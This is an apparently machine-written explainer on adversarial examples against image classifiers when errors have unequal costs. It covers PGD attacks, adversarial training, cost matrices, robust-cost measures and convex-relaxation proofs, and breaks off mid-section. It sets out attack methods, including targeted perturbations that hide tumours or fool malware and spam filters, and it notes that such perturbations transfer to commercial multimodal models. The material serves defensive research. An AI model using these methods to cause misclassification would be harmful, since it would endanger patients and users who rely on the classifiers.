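# Adversarial robustness when errors have unequal costs, and feature denoising as an architectural defence

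## Adversarial examples and unequal error costs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Researchers have studied the problem most in image classifiers, where a change that no person would notice can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Some of these errors do far more harm than others. If a classifier labels a malignant skin lesion as benign, the lesion may not be treated in time, while labelling a benign lesion as malignant usually leads to an unnecessary biopsy. Likewise, a malware scanner's failure to catch malware does more damage than blocking a harmless program.

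Overall accuracy can almost completely hide harmful errors. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that label each pixel of an image taken during brain surgery as normal tissue, tumour, blood vessel or background. The attack aimed to make the classifiers label tumour as normal tissue. Under attack, a network called HybridSN labelled only 7.98% of tumour pixels correctly, but it made no mistakes on the other three classes. Because tumour made up less than 4% of the pixels, the network still labelled 96.59% of all pixels correctly. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would have seen it fall by at most three and a half points.

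### What the attacker may change

An image classifier computes a score for each class from the pixel values and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax formula converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities. Before computing the scores, a convolutional network (the usual kind for images) computes *feature maps*, grids of numbers that record where and how strongly a learned pattern occurs in the image.

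*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compares feature maps for a photograph of a digital clock before and after an attack that changed the prediction to "space heater". Strong values sat mostly on meaningful content in the clean photograph, but also appeared all over irrelevant regions in the attacked one. The attacker has to keep the change to the pixels small, but the resulting change to the features has no such limit and grows from layer to layer. The evidence for this "feature noise" is mostly pictures, since Xie and colleagues found the noise hard to quantify.

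*Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) gives the usual definition of "small". For an image x₀ whose true class is y₀, an adversarial example is any image x within a distance ε (epsilon) of x₀ that the classifier assigns to a class other than y₀. The true class is the *seed class*, and the wrong class the attacker wants is the *target class*. The distance ε is the *perturbation budget*, and its value is meaningful only when the norm (the way of measuring distance) and the pixel scale are also given.

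Most work on this subject uses one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value, so an attacker with budget ε may change every value by up to ε. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. Budgets under the two norms are not directly comparable. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of 1.74.

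The fractions come from the pixel scale. Digital images usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many authors rescale this to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 4/255 means four brightness levels, about 0.016 after rescaling, and 16/255 means sixteen levels, about 0.063. Some authors drop the denominator, as Xie and colleagues do when they write ε = 16. Budgets have to stay fairly small for the question to make sense, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

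Norms are a convenient way to limit perturbations, but Zhang and Evans concede that they match human perception poorly, and real attackers have no reason to stay within them. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained a generative network to remove cancerous tissue from mammograms. Of 44 positive images that a diagnostic model had classified correctly, it classified 42 as negative after the edit. Such edits change the image's medical content, and a network's robustness within some small ε implies little about its robustness to them.

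What the attacker knows also matters. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define a *white-box* attacker as one with complete access to the model, including its architecture and weights, and a *black-box* attacker as one who can only observe its outputs. Black-box attackers often succeed anyway, because an example built against one model tends to fool others. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, had high success with both kinds of attack on classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. Newer systems are also vulnerable. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used decade-old techniques to build perturbations against public image models and found that these transferred reliably to commercial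 systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They called visual robustness "largely unsolved".

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard white-box attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the true class, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the budget back within it.

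Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale. A pixel value that was originally 120 may therefore range from 112 to 128. If earlier steps have raised it to 127 and the gradient there is +0.003, the next step adds 2 to give 129, and the projection sets the value back to 128. If the gradient is −0.4, the step subtracts 2 to give 125, which is within the budget and stands. Both steps change the value by 2 because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. The attack normally starts from a random point within the budget and updates all 3,072 values at each step. To make the model predict a chosen target class, the attacker replaces y with that class and steps down the loss instead of up.

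The same loss yields a defence. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss low on natural images. *Adversarial training* looks for weights that make it low on the worst image the budget allows, which is a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, where δ is the perturbation. The outer minimum is the training, and E is the average over images and their labels. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the network's current weights, updates the weights on the attacked images, and repeats this for each batch. Xie and colleagues ran 30 PGD steps before every update on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which took roughly thirty times as much computation as ordinary training. Their ResNet-101, a standard network, took about 38 hours to train on 128 GPUs.

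If the trainer could solve the inner maximum exactly, a low enough loss would guarantee that no allowed attack works. PGD finds a high-loss point within the budget, but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues argue that the difference is small in practice, because PGD runs from 100,000 random starts around the same image ended at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjecture that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence is limited to gradient attacks, and they grant that there may be isolated worse points that PGD does not find. The attack used in training also matters a good deal, since networks trained against a single large gradient step at the full budget overfitted to that step and had no resistance to PGD.

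Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's *robust accuracy*, the share of test images still classified correctly after a stated attack, was 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. They described this as significant but "still far from satisfactory".

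### The cost matrix

Robust accuracy counts every error once. A *cost matrix* C weights errors by harm: the entry C(j,k) is the harm done when an input of class j comes out as class k. Correct answers, on the diagonal, normally cost nothing. For a skin-lesion classifier with two benign classes and one malignant class, a clinic might write down something like this:

| True class | Classified as mole | Classified as keratosis | Classified as melanoma |
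|---|---|---|---|
| Mole (benign) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Keratosis (benign) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Melanoma (malignant) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but applying the cost ratio considerably changes the assessment of a real model. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) reports 314 errors by a skin-lesion classifier that was not under attack. The classifier labelled benign lesions malignant in 153 cases and malignant lesions benign in 67, and the other 94 errors were confusions within one diagnostic category. Missed malignancies are therefore 21% of the errors. If each costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and confusions within a category cost nothing, missed malignancies account for 670 of 823 units of cost, or 81%. An attacker can make this much worse, because the errors an attack causes need not occur in their natural proportions.

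The entries in a cost matrix depend on whose harm they measure. Zhang and Evans measure harm to whoever deploys the model, which can reverse which error gets the larger entry. Finlayson and colleagues point out that US insurers pay doctors and hospitals according to the recorded diagnosis, that some providers already exaggerate diagnoses to bill more, and that insurers will probably come to require an algorithm's confirmation before they pay. A fraudulent clinic would then want benign lesions to be classified as malignant. The insurer's matrix would have a large entry for that error, while the patient's would have a small one.

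The entries of a cost matrix also need a common baseline. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows this with a published matrix for bank loans, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. The 5 is an actual loss, but the 1 is a missed profit, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the customer was. The two costs are therefore measured from different baselines. A bank with one case of each of the four outcomes ends up 8 units poorer than a bank that makes four good loans, but the matrix puts the difference at 6. This inconsistency does not change the best decision for any single customer, but it distorts totals. That matters for measures such as *robust cost*, which adds up the costs of all the errors that a proof has failed to rule out.

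### The cost-sensitive threshold

Without an attacker, the way to use a cost matrix is well understood. Elkan's rule is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost: for each candidate class k, add up C(j,k) over all true classes j, weighting each term by the probability of j given the input, and choose the k with the smallest sum. (Elkan puts the predicted class first in the matrix, as do Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, so their tables are transposed relative to the one above.)

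With two classes the rule reduces to a threshold. Let p be the probability that a lesion is malignant, c_FP the cost of a false positive (a benign lesion called malignant) and c_FN the cost of a false negative (a malignant lesion called benign), with correct answers free. Calling the lesion malignant is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · c_FP. Calling it benign has an expected cost of p · c_FN. "Malignant" is the better answer when

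(1 − p) · c_FP ≤ p · c_FN, which rearranges to p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

When both errors have equal costs, the threshold is one half. If missing a malignant lesion is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, about 0.09, so the classifier should report a lesion as malignant even when it is nine times as likely to be benign.

The rule depends on the quality of the probabilities. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that for a fixed cost ratio the classifier needs good calibration only at the threshold. If the threshold is 0.09, about 9% of the lesions that score 0.09 should be malignant, and other scores need only fall on the correct side of it. This is a fairly mild condition on natural images.

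The cost-based threshold is unreliable under attack, because a score of 0.09 reflects how often natural lesions with that score turn out to be malignant, and an attacked image does not come from that population. Lowering the threshold from 1/2 to 1/11 does make it a little harder to hide a melanoma. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the threshold moves from 0 to −2.3. If a melanoma starts at p = 0.99, or log-odds of 4.6, the attacker must lower its log-odds by 6.9 instead of 4.6. An attacker who wants a false alarm has 2.3 less to cover. This shift depends only on the cost ratio, not on how far a perturbation of size ε can move the network's scores, which may be very far in an undefended network. Zhang and Evans tested standard cost-sensitive classifiers against attacks and found them ineffective, as they had expected.

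### Where an architectural defence comes in

A designer uses a cost matrix to specify which errors to prevent. Preventing them under attack requires limiting how far the network's scores can move, which broadly can be done through training or through the architecture. Zhang and Evans put the matrix into the training objective, which concentrates the network's robustness on the pairs of classes that are costly to confuse. Xie and colleagues change the architecture by inserting blocks that filter the feature maps inside the network, to try to remove some of the noise that an attack creates there. These blocks are meant to make errors in general harder to cause, regardless of which class an image might be assigned to.

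The two approaches are compatible, and cost-sensitive training may depend on the network's architecture. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, while larger ones resisted the attack. But a filter could raise robust accuracy by several points across a thousand classes without making the one costly confusion any harder to cause. If the costly class is rare, as tumour was in the brain images, errors on it would barely affect the average.

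Both kinds of claim therefore need to be tested with attacks. Attacks on a cost-sensitive defence should target the high-cost errors in the matrix. Attacks on an architectural defence should be adapted to the new component, because a component can also produce *gradient masking*, in which misleading gradients make PGD fail although adversarial examples still exist. Wiyatno and colleagues describe how several defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 turned out to rely on gradient masking, and how attackers got around them shortly after the acceptance decisions.

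## Measuring attacks when errors have different costs

To measure how much harm an attacker does, someone first has to put numbers into the cost matrix. Nearly everyone agrees that missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm, but *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack, 2019) points out that it is much harder to say whether it is ten, a hundred or a thousand times worse. The medical example in *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes* (2021) uses a ratio of 100 to 1. Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 lowers the probability above which a classifier should report a lesion as malignant from about 9% to about 1%.

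### Filling in the matrix

Elkan gives some checks for a cost matrix. An error should cost more than the correct answer for the same true class. And no answer should cost at least as much as another for every true class, because a classifier could then minimise cost without ever giving it. The illustrative skin-lesion matrix with costs of 10 and 1 fails the second check, since calling a lesion a keratosis always costs the same as calling it a mole. A classifier could drop the label "keratosis" without increasing its cost. That is fine if the clinic treats the two conditions alike, but otherwise the clinic should enter a small cost, say 0.1, for confusing them.

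Multiplying every entry in the cost matrix by the same positive number changes the unit of cost but not the decisions. It also multiplies the total cost by that number, so totals of 2 under one matrix and 4 under another don't show which classifier is safer.

Sometimes the cost of an error depends on the particular input as well as its class. In Elkan's credit-card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a legitimate transaction earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 transaction when the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 transaction when it is above 4%. A cost matrix with one row for "fraud" cannot represent costs that vary with the amount, though the designer can split fraud into several classes by size. The split matters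 more when there is an attacker, because a fraudster chooses the amount.

Problems with many classes need a simplified cost matrix. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow 999,000 possible errors, too many to assign costs individually. Hartnett and colleagues arbitrarily divided the classes into 100 "sensitive" and 900 "insensitive" ones, which reduced the matrix to four numbers. Labelling a sensitive class as insensitive cost 200, and the reverse cost 5. Confusing two sensitive classes cost 2, and confusing two insensitive classes cost 1. They chose these values so that the costs would make a visible difference without making the classifier always predict a sensitive class.

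A useful baseline is the average cost of a classifier that ignores the image. With this matrix, always predicting the same sensitive class gives an average cost of 4.70 per image. The adversarially trained network that Hartnett and colleagues tested did worse than this on clean images when it predicted the most probable class, with an average cost of 6.47. When it predicted the class with the lowest expected cost instead, the average fell to 2.38.

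### What the attacker gains

Zhang and Evans set costs according to the harm to the deployer, whereas in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) a cost of zero means that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause that error. Harm and incentive often differ, because many errors harm the deployer without benefiting anyone. Zhang and Evans give the example of a scanner that flags a harmless program as malicious. This harms the deployer in ordinary use, but an attacker may gain only from getting malware through.

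A defender may well need two cost matrices, one that weights the errors the classifier makes in everyday use and one that weights the errors an attacker would try to cause, with zeros elsewhere. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, use the simplest version of the second matrix, in which attackers only try to make one sensitive class, such as spam, pass as the other. Each zero is a guess that nobody would want to cause that error, and a wrong guess leaves an attack unmeasured. A hospital might assume that nobody would want benign lesions to look malignant, and overlook that a clinic can bill more for malignant ones.

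*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the filter and the spammer had separate payoffs. The filter gained 1 for each email it classified correctly and lost 1 for each spam it let through. For each legitimate email it blocked, it lost 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment. The spammer gained 20 for each spam delivered and nothing from any other outcome. The spammer therefore had no incentive to cause the filter's most costly error, and a defender who used the filter's everyday costs to predict attacks would have guarded against the wrong error.

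Each change also had a cost for the spammer, for example 1 for each word added to an email. For each spam message that the filter would catch, the spammer found the lowest-cost set of changes that would get it through, and made them if they cost less than 20. To counter this, an adapted filter identified, for each incoming email, the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into exactly that email, and added up their probabilities. On a collection of 2,893 emails, 481 of them spam, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The adapted filter missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adapted filter missed 164.

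This recovery depends on strong assumptions: each side knows the other's payoffs, the spammer knows the original filter exactly, and the spammer always makes the lowest-cost change possible. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other in the word-adding version, the filter's payoff kept alternating between two values, because words that looked innocent in one round looked suspicious in the next. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the attacker's perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied attackers who have to reverse-engineer the filter. Dritsoula et al. (2017) studied a game in which the attacker weighs the benefit of attacking against the cost of detection, and the defender weighs detections against false alarms. They gave an efficient algorithm for finding every Nash equilibrium of this game (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve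 on alone).

Because minimising the actual cost on training data is generally intractable, *Adversarial Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Asif, Xing and colleagues, 2015) treats properties of the data as uncertain and looks for the classifier with the lowest worst-case cost. This minimax approach resembles adversarial training in form, but its adversary represents uncertainty about the data. Zhang and Evans object that the methods of both Dalvi and Asif were designed for simple linear classifiers and tested only against specific adversaries, which gives no guarantee against others.

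Some researchers still measure security by what an attack costs the attacker. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) reports that doubling the cost of changing a site's surface features doubled the median cost of evading a detector, from 2 to 4. Varying the cost of changing the site's infrastructure made no difference, because the lowest-cost evasion rarely involved such changes. More accurate detectors did not cost more to evade while low-cost changes remained available.

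### Cost-sensitive robust error and robust cost

Zhang and Evans replaced the penalty for each change with a fixed limit, so an attacker can make any perturbation of size up to ε but no larger. They then defined two measures of what an attacker could do within this limit.

Both measures use the *margin*, the score of the true class minus the score of a target class. To make the network predict the target, an attack has to push this margin below zero while staying within its budget. Finding the smallest possible margin exactly usually takes too much computation, but faster methods can compute a guaranteed lower bound, J. If J is at least zero, no attack within the budget can make the network predict that target for that input. If J is negative, such an attack may or may not exist.

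The *cost-sensitive robust error* applies when a designer only wants to say which errors matter. Call a seed class costly if at least one of its entries in the matrix is above zero. Then

cost-sensitive robust error = 1 − (inputs with J ≥ 0 for every costly target) / (all inputs from costly seed classes)

The *robust cost* uses the actual entries:

robust cost = (sum over inputs from costly seed classes, and over their targets k, of C(y,k) wherever J < 0) / (all inputs from costly seed classes)

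Suppose a test set has ten melanomas, melanoma is the only costly seed class, and labelling a melanoma as a mole or a keratosis costs 10. For seven of the melanomas, the proof rules out both benign labels. For two, it rules out "mole" but not "keratosis", and for the last it rules out neither. The cost-sensitive robust error is 30%, and the robust cost is (10 + 10 + 20)/10 = 4.

The denominators include only inputs from costly seed classes, so harmless inputs cannot dilute the result. If tumour were the only costly seed class in the brain-surgery images and every other label were a costly target, the attack that barely changed overall accuracy would produce a cost-sensitive robust error of at least 92%.

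Neither measure penalises errors that have zero cost in the matrix. In the example above, a network that classified every image as melanoma would have a cost-sensitive robust error of 0%, so both measures need to appear next to ordinary classification error.

### Upper bounds from proofs, lower bounds from attacks

Proof-based figures give an upper bound on the worst harm an attacker could do within the budget, because an attack may not exist even when a proof fails. Figures from actual attacks give a lower bound, because a better attack may succeed where those tried have failed.

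The gap can be anything from zero to almost the whole range. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports an exact method that closed it for two small networks trained on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. For every test image, it found either an adversarial example or a proof that none existed. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) covers proofs that need less computation, of the kind Zhang and Evans used, and reports very loose upper bounds for networks from ordinary or adversarial training. The bounds were much tighter for networks trained to optimise the proof itself. A high robust cost can therefore mean that a network is vulnerable, or only that it was not trained to be easy to verify.

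Lower bounds depend just as much on the attack, and the attack that lowers accuracy most may not raise the cost most. Hartnett and colleagues ran ten-step attacks with a budget of 16/255 against an adversarially trained ImageNet network that predicted the most probable class. Pushing each image towards a randomly chosen class lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 57.0% and raised the average cost from 6.47 to 8.44. They also designed an attack that raises the expected cost of the classifier's lowest-cost answer, which drives the probabilities towards a point where every answer has the same expected cost. This attack left accuracy higher, at 60.1%, but raised the average cost to 13.94.

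These are also loose lower bounds, since increasing the number of steps to 100 or 200 made many of the attacks considerably stronger. After ten steps, targeting costly classes did no better than targeting random ones (8.45 against 8.44), but it did better with more steps.

The choice of inputs can also distort a comparison. Malware researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of correctly detected malware that an attacker can get past the detector, so each detector is tested on a different set of files. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) avoids this by attacking only malware that every detector catches at the same false-positive rate. This isolates the effect of the attack but leaves out malware that a detector misses even without an attack. Suppose one detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and loses 10% of those under attack, while another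 catches 980 and loses 15%. The first has the lower attack success rate, but the defender is worse off with it because it lets through 190 files in total, compared with 167 for the second.

### A two-class example with an exact answer

In very simple cases, the worst-case cost can be calculated exactly. For example, suppose a medical test gives each patient a score x. The scores are normally distributed with mean μ = +1 for patients with the disease and −1 for healthy patients, and standard deviation s = 0.5 in both groups. The two groups are equally common. The classifier reports disease when x is above a threshold t. A missed case costs r = 10 and a false alarm costs 1. An attacker can shift any patient's x by up to ε = 0.5.

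The worst attack lowers x by 0.5 for every patient with the disease and raises it by 0.5 for every healthy one. This has the same effect as moving the two means to +m and −m, where m = μ − ε = 0.5. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the average cost under attack is

½ · [ r · Φ((t − m)/s) + Φ(−(t + m)/s) ]

Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases and adds false alarms. The best threshold is the point where a small move saves exactly as much as it costs, which happens when r times the diseased group's density at t equals the healthy group's density there. Taking logarithms of the two normal densities gives

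ln r = [ (t − m)² − (t + m)² ] / 2s² = −2tm/s²

and therefore

t = −s² · ln r / (2(μ − ε))

Without an attacker ε is zero and the best threshold is −0.288. With the attacker it moves to −0.576.

| Threshold | Missed cases under attack | False alarms under attack | Average cost under attack | Average cost without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| −0.288 | 5.8% | 33.6% | 0.46 | 0.06 |
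| −0.576 | 1.6% | 56.0% | 0.36 | 0.10 |

Ignoring the test and reporting disease for everyone would cost 0.50. Against this attacker, the everyday threshold of −0.288 is only slightly better than that. The threshold of −0.576 is clearly better, but under attack it produces false alarms for more than half of healthy patients, and without an attack it costs more than the everyday threshold.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result for two Gaussian classes of unequal size. Unequal costs work the same way, since weighting a missed case ten times as heavily has the same effect on the best threshold as making the disease ten times as common. The paper also shows that no classifier, including a deep network with unlimited data, can beat the simple threshold in this setting. If the classes are equally common and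 the errors equally costly, the best threshold is zero with or without an attacker, so the same threshold minimises both everyday cost and cost under attack. The conflict between the two in this model therefore comes entirely from the inequality in class sizes or error costs.

An attacker also makes it more important to get the cost ratio right. Changing the ratio from 10 to 100 moves the best threshold by a further 0.288 without an attacker and by a further 0.576 with one. At a ratio of 100, the threshold that is best under attack causes false alarms for 62% of healthy patients when nobody attacks and for 90% when someone does.

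The average cost also depends heavily on the attacker's goal. If the attacker only wants to hide disease and leaves healthy patients alone, the best threshold is −0.634, close to the −0.576 for an attacker who also causes false alarms, but the average cost falls from 0.36 to 0.17. Most of the drop is due to fewer false alarms, since this attacker has no reason to cause them.

Dobriban and colleagues describe three Gaussian classes in a row, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the data, where the classifier that minimises robust error never predicts the middle class. If errors on the middle class were the costly ones, a designer who minimised unweighted robust error would end up with a classifier that gets every input from that class wrong.

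### Ordinary cost-sensitive training on handwritten digits

In the Gaussian example, a classifier that takes account of costs does much better under attack even if its designer never thought about attackers. Zhang and Evans tested whether the same is true of neural networks. They used MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 on the 0–1 scale, and a matrix loosely based on someone who forges cheques. Reading a digit i as a larger digit j cost (j − i)², so that turning a 1 into a 9 cost 64. Reading it as a smaller digit cost 0.1. They trained four networks:

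| Training | Classification error | Everyday cost | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 0.054 | 85.197 |
| Ordinary cost-sensitive | 2.57% | 0.016 | 85.197 |
| Robust, all errors equal | 3.49% | 0.252 | 1.982 |
| Robust, cost-sensitive | 3.38% | 0.060 | 0.915 |

The everyday cost is the average cost of the errors on unaltered test images. Ordinary cost-sensitive training cut it by about 70%, but nearly tripled the total number of errors and left the robust cost unchanged. Training for robustness to all errors equally gave a far lower robust cost but the highest everyday cost of the four. Adding the cost matrix to the robust training objective lowered both costs.

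The identical figures of 85.197 look like a coincidence, but they are the highest value that robust cost can take here. To see this, add up the cost of all nine wrong answers for each digit:

| True digit | Test images | Sum of the nine costs | Highest single cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 285.0 | 81 |
| 1 | 1,135 | 204.1 | 64 |
| 2 | 1,032 | 140.2 | 49 |
| 3 | 1,010 | 91.3 | 36 |
| 4 | 982 | 55.4 | 25 |
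| 5 | 892 | 30.5 | 16 |
| 6 | 958 | 14.6 | 9 |
| 7 | 1,028 | 5.7 | 4 |
| 8 | 974 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 9 | 1,009 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Weighting the sums by the number of test images gives an average of 85.197. Both ordinary networks therefore reached the maximum, so the proof failed for all 90,000 combinations of a test image and a wrong digit.

Zhang and Evans conclude that ordinary cost-sensitive training does not improve robust cost. That is true of the guaranteed bound on cost, but the bound is at its maximum for both networks, so it cannot show whether one is harder to attack than the other. The proofs behind it are also known to be loose for ordinary networks, so comparing the two would take actual attacks. The results of Hartnett and colleagues suggest that cost-sensitive predictions do help once a network has some resistance. Under their most harmful ten-step attack, predicting the class with the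 lowest expected cost reduced the average cost from 13.94 to 3.50, although accuracy also fell from 60.1% to 49.2%.

The ceiling of 85.197 also overstates what an attacker could achieve, because robust cost adds up all the targets that the proof fails to rule out, while an attacked image ends up in only one class. If we count only the costliest of these targets for each image, the ceiling is about 29.2. Everyday cost already counts one outcome per image, so comparing it directly with robust cost is misleading.

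Adding up the costs of different targets can reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose that for an image of a 0, the proof for one network fails only for the target 9, which costs 81. For a second network it fails for 7 and 8, which cost 49 and 64. The first network has the lower robust cost, 81 to 113, although the worst single attack on the second costs only 64. The sum is a valid upper bound, and Zhang and Evans defend it on the intuition that an image is more dangerous if an attacker can push it into more costly classes. But the maximum is a tighter bound, and it needs no computation beyond the proofs themselves.

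A program can also have a low robust cost and still be inaccurate. One that always answered "0", with equal scores for the other nine digits, would be wrong about 90% of the time, but its robust cost under this matrix would be 0.09, a tenth of the best result in the experiment.

### Which errors are easy to cause

The matrix gives the harm of each error, but the damage also depends on how easily an attacker can cause that error, which varies widely between pairs of classes. Zhang and Evans measured this variation on an MNIST network trained for robustness to all errors equally. Its overall robust error, the share of test images for which the proof of robustness failed for at least one wrong digit, was 13.80%. The proof failed for only 0.26% of images of a 1 (three images) when the target was 9, but for about 10% of images of a 9 when the target was 4.

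Zhang and Evans note that vulnerability seems to follow visual similarity. Vulnerability also differs between seed classes. The proof failed for at least one target on 22.28% of 8s and 3.67% of 0s. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255, a comparable network had a robust error of 57.2% for dogs and 35.6% for trucks.

Differences of this size can outweigh the entries in the cost matrix. If reading a 1 as a 9 had a cost of 10 and reading a 9 as a 4 had a cost of 1, the bound on the expected harm would be about 0.03 per image of a 1 and 0.10 per image of a 9, so the lower-cost error would have the higher bound.

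Attacks show the same unevenness, so loose proofs are not its only cause. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports targeted attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Against a ResNet, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time when the target was "bicycle" and 14.6% when it was "road". Four other networks showed the same pattern. The paper attributes this to some classes depending on features, such as colours, that are hard to imitate with a small perturbation.

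Untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong answer, are a particularly poor guide to a specific costly error. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an attack on ImageNet classifiers that uses simple image filters. Of the successful attacks, 39.1% produced the label "window screen", compared with the 0.1% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly across classes. When the attack could distort the images more, "swing" became the most common label, at 20.1%, and "window screen" was no longer in the top five. An estimate of average cost based on this attack would mostly reflect the cost-matrix entries for window screens or swings. An attacker who wanted a particular costly error would target it directly, and could succeed far more often than the untargeted results suggest.

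## Training a network to resist the costly errors

Training a network to be provably robust against costly errors requires a lower bound J on the margin for every image and every costly target class. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) gives a way to compute this bound fast enough to use during training. Zhang and Evans then added the cost matrix.

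### A lower bound on each margin

Most of a network's layers only multiply and add, which makes their largest and smallest outputs fairly easy to calculate. The difficulty comes from the rectified linear units (ReLUs) between them, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero: z = max(0, ẑ). Each unit's input can be positive or negative, so every unit can double the number of combinations to check.

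Wong and Kolter first find a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u for each unit's input, over all perturbations within the budget. If both limits are on the same side of zero, the unit is simply linear. If they are on opposite sides, the method replaces the unit's bent line with the triangle around it:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

This is a *convex relaxation*. It enlarges the set of possible outputs to a shape without dents, over which a linear function is easy to minimise. With ℓ = −1 and u = 3, for example, an input of 0 produces an output of 0, but the triangle includes outputs up to 0.75. The enlarged set contains every real output, so if the margin is positive throughout the set, it is positive for every real output.

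Finding the smallest margin is now a linear program, but solving one for every image and target would still take too long. Wong and Kolter use the program's dual, a companion problem in which any valid solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. They choose one valid solution by formula, and a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network evaluates it. This amounts to enclosing each uncertain unit between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − ℓ), which makes the bound linear in the pixel values:

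J = (value of the linear function at the image) − ε · (sum of the absolute values of its coefficients) − slack

The middle term is the most an attacker can gain by moving every pixel by ε in the worst direction. The slack is the sum of the gaps between the parallel lines, each weighted by how strongly its unit can lower the margin. Applying the same calculation layer by layer gives the limits ℓ and u.

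A proof can fail even when no attack exists. Suppose, for example, that two units receive the same input, between −1 and 3, and the margin is 0.5 plus the first unit's output minus the second's. The outputs are always equal, so the margin is always 0.5. But the relaxation treats the units separately, so at an input of 0 it allows the first to output 0 and the second 0.75, which gives J = −0.25.

Training can reduce this looseness. Wong and Kolter replaced the real margins in the usual cross-entropy loss with the bounds, so that each image contributes log(1 + Σ exp(−J)), where the sum runs over all wrong classes. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, they proved that no attack could raise the trained network's test error above 5.82%, and PGD raised it to 4.11%. For an ordinary network, the same method could not rule out an error of 100%, and PGD reached 81.68%. Training with the bounds also raised clean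 error from 1.07% to 1.80% and took about 100 to 1,000 times as long.

### The cost-weighted objective

Zhang and Evans keep the ordinary loss on unaltered images and add a penalty for costly errors that the proof fails to rule out:

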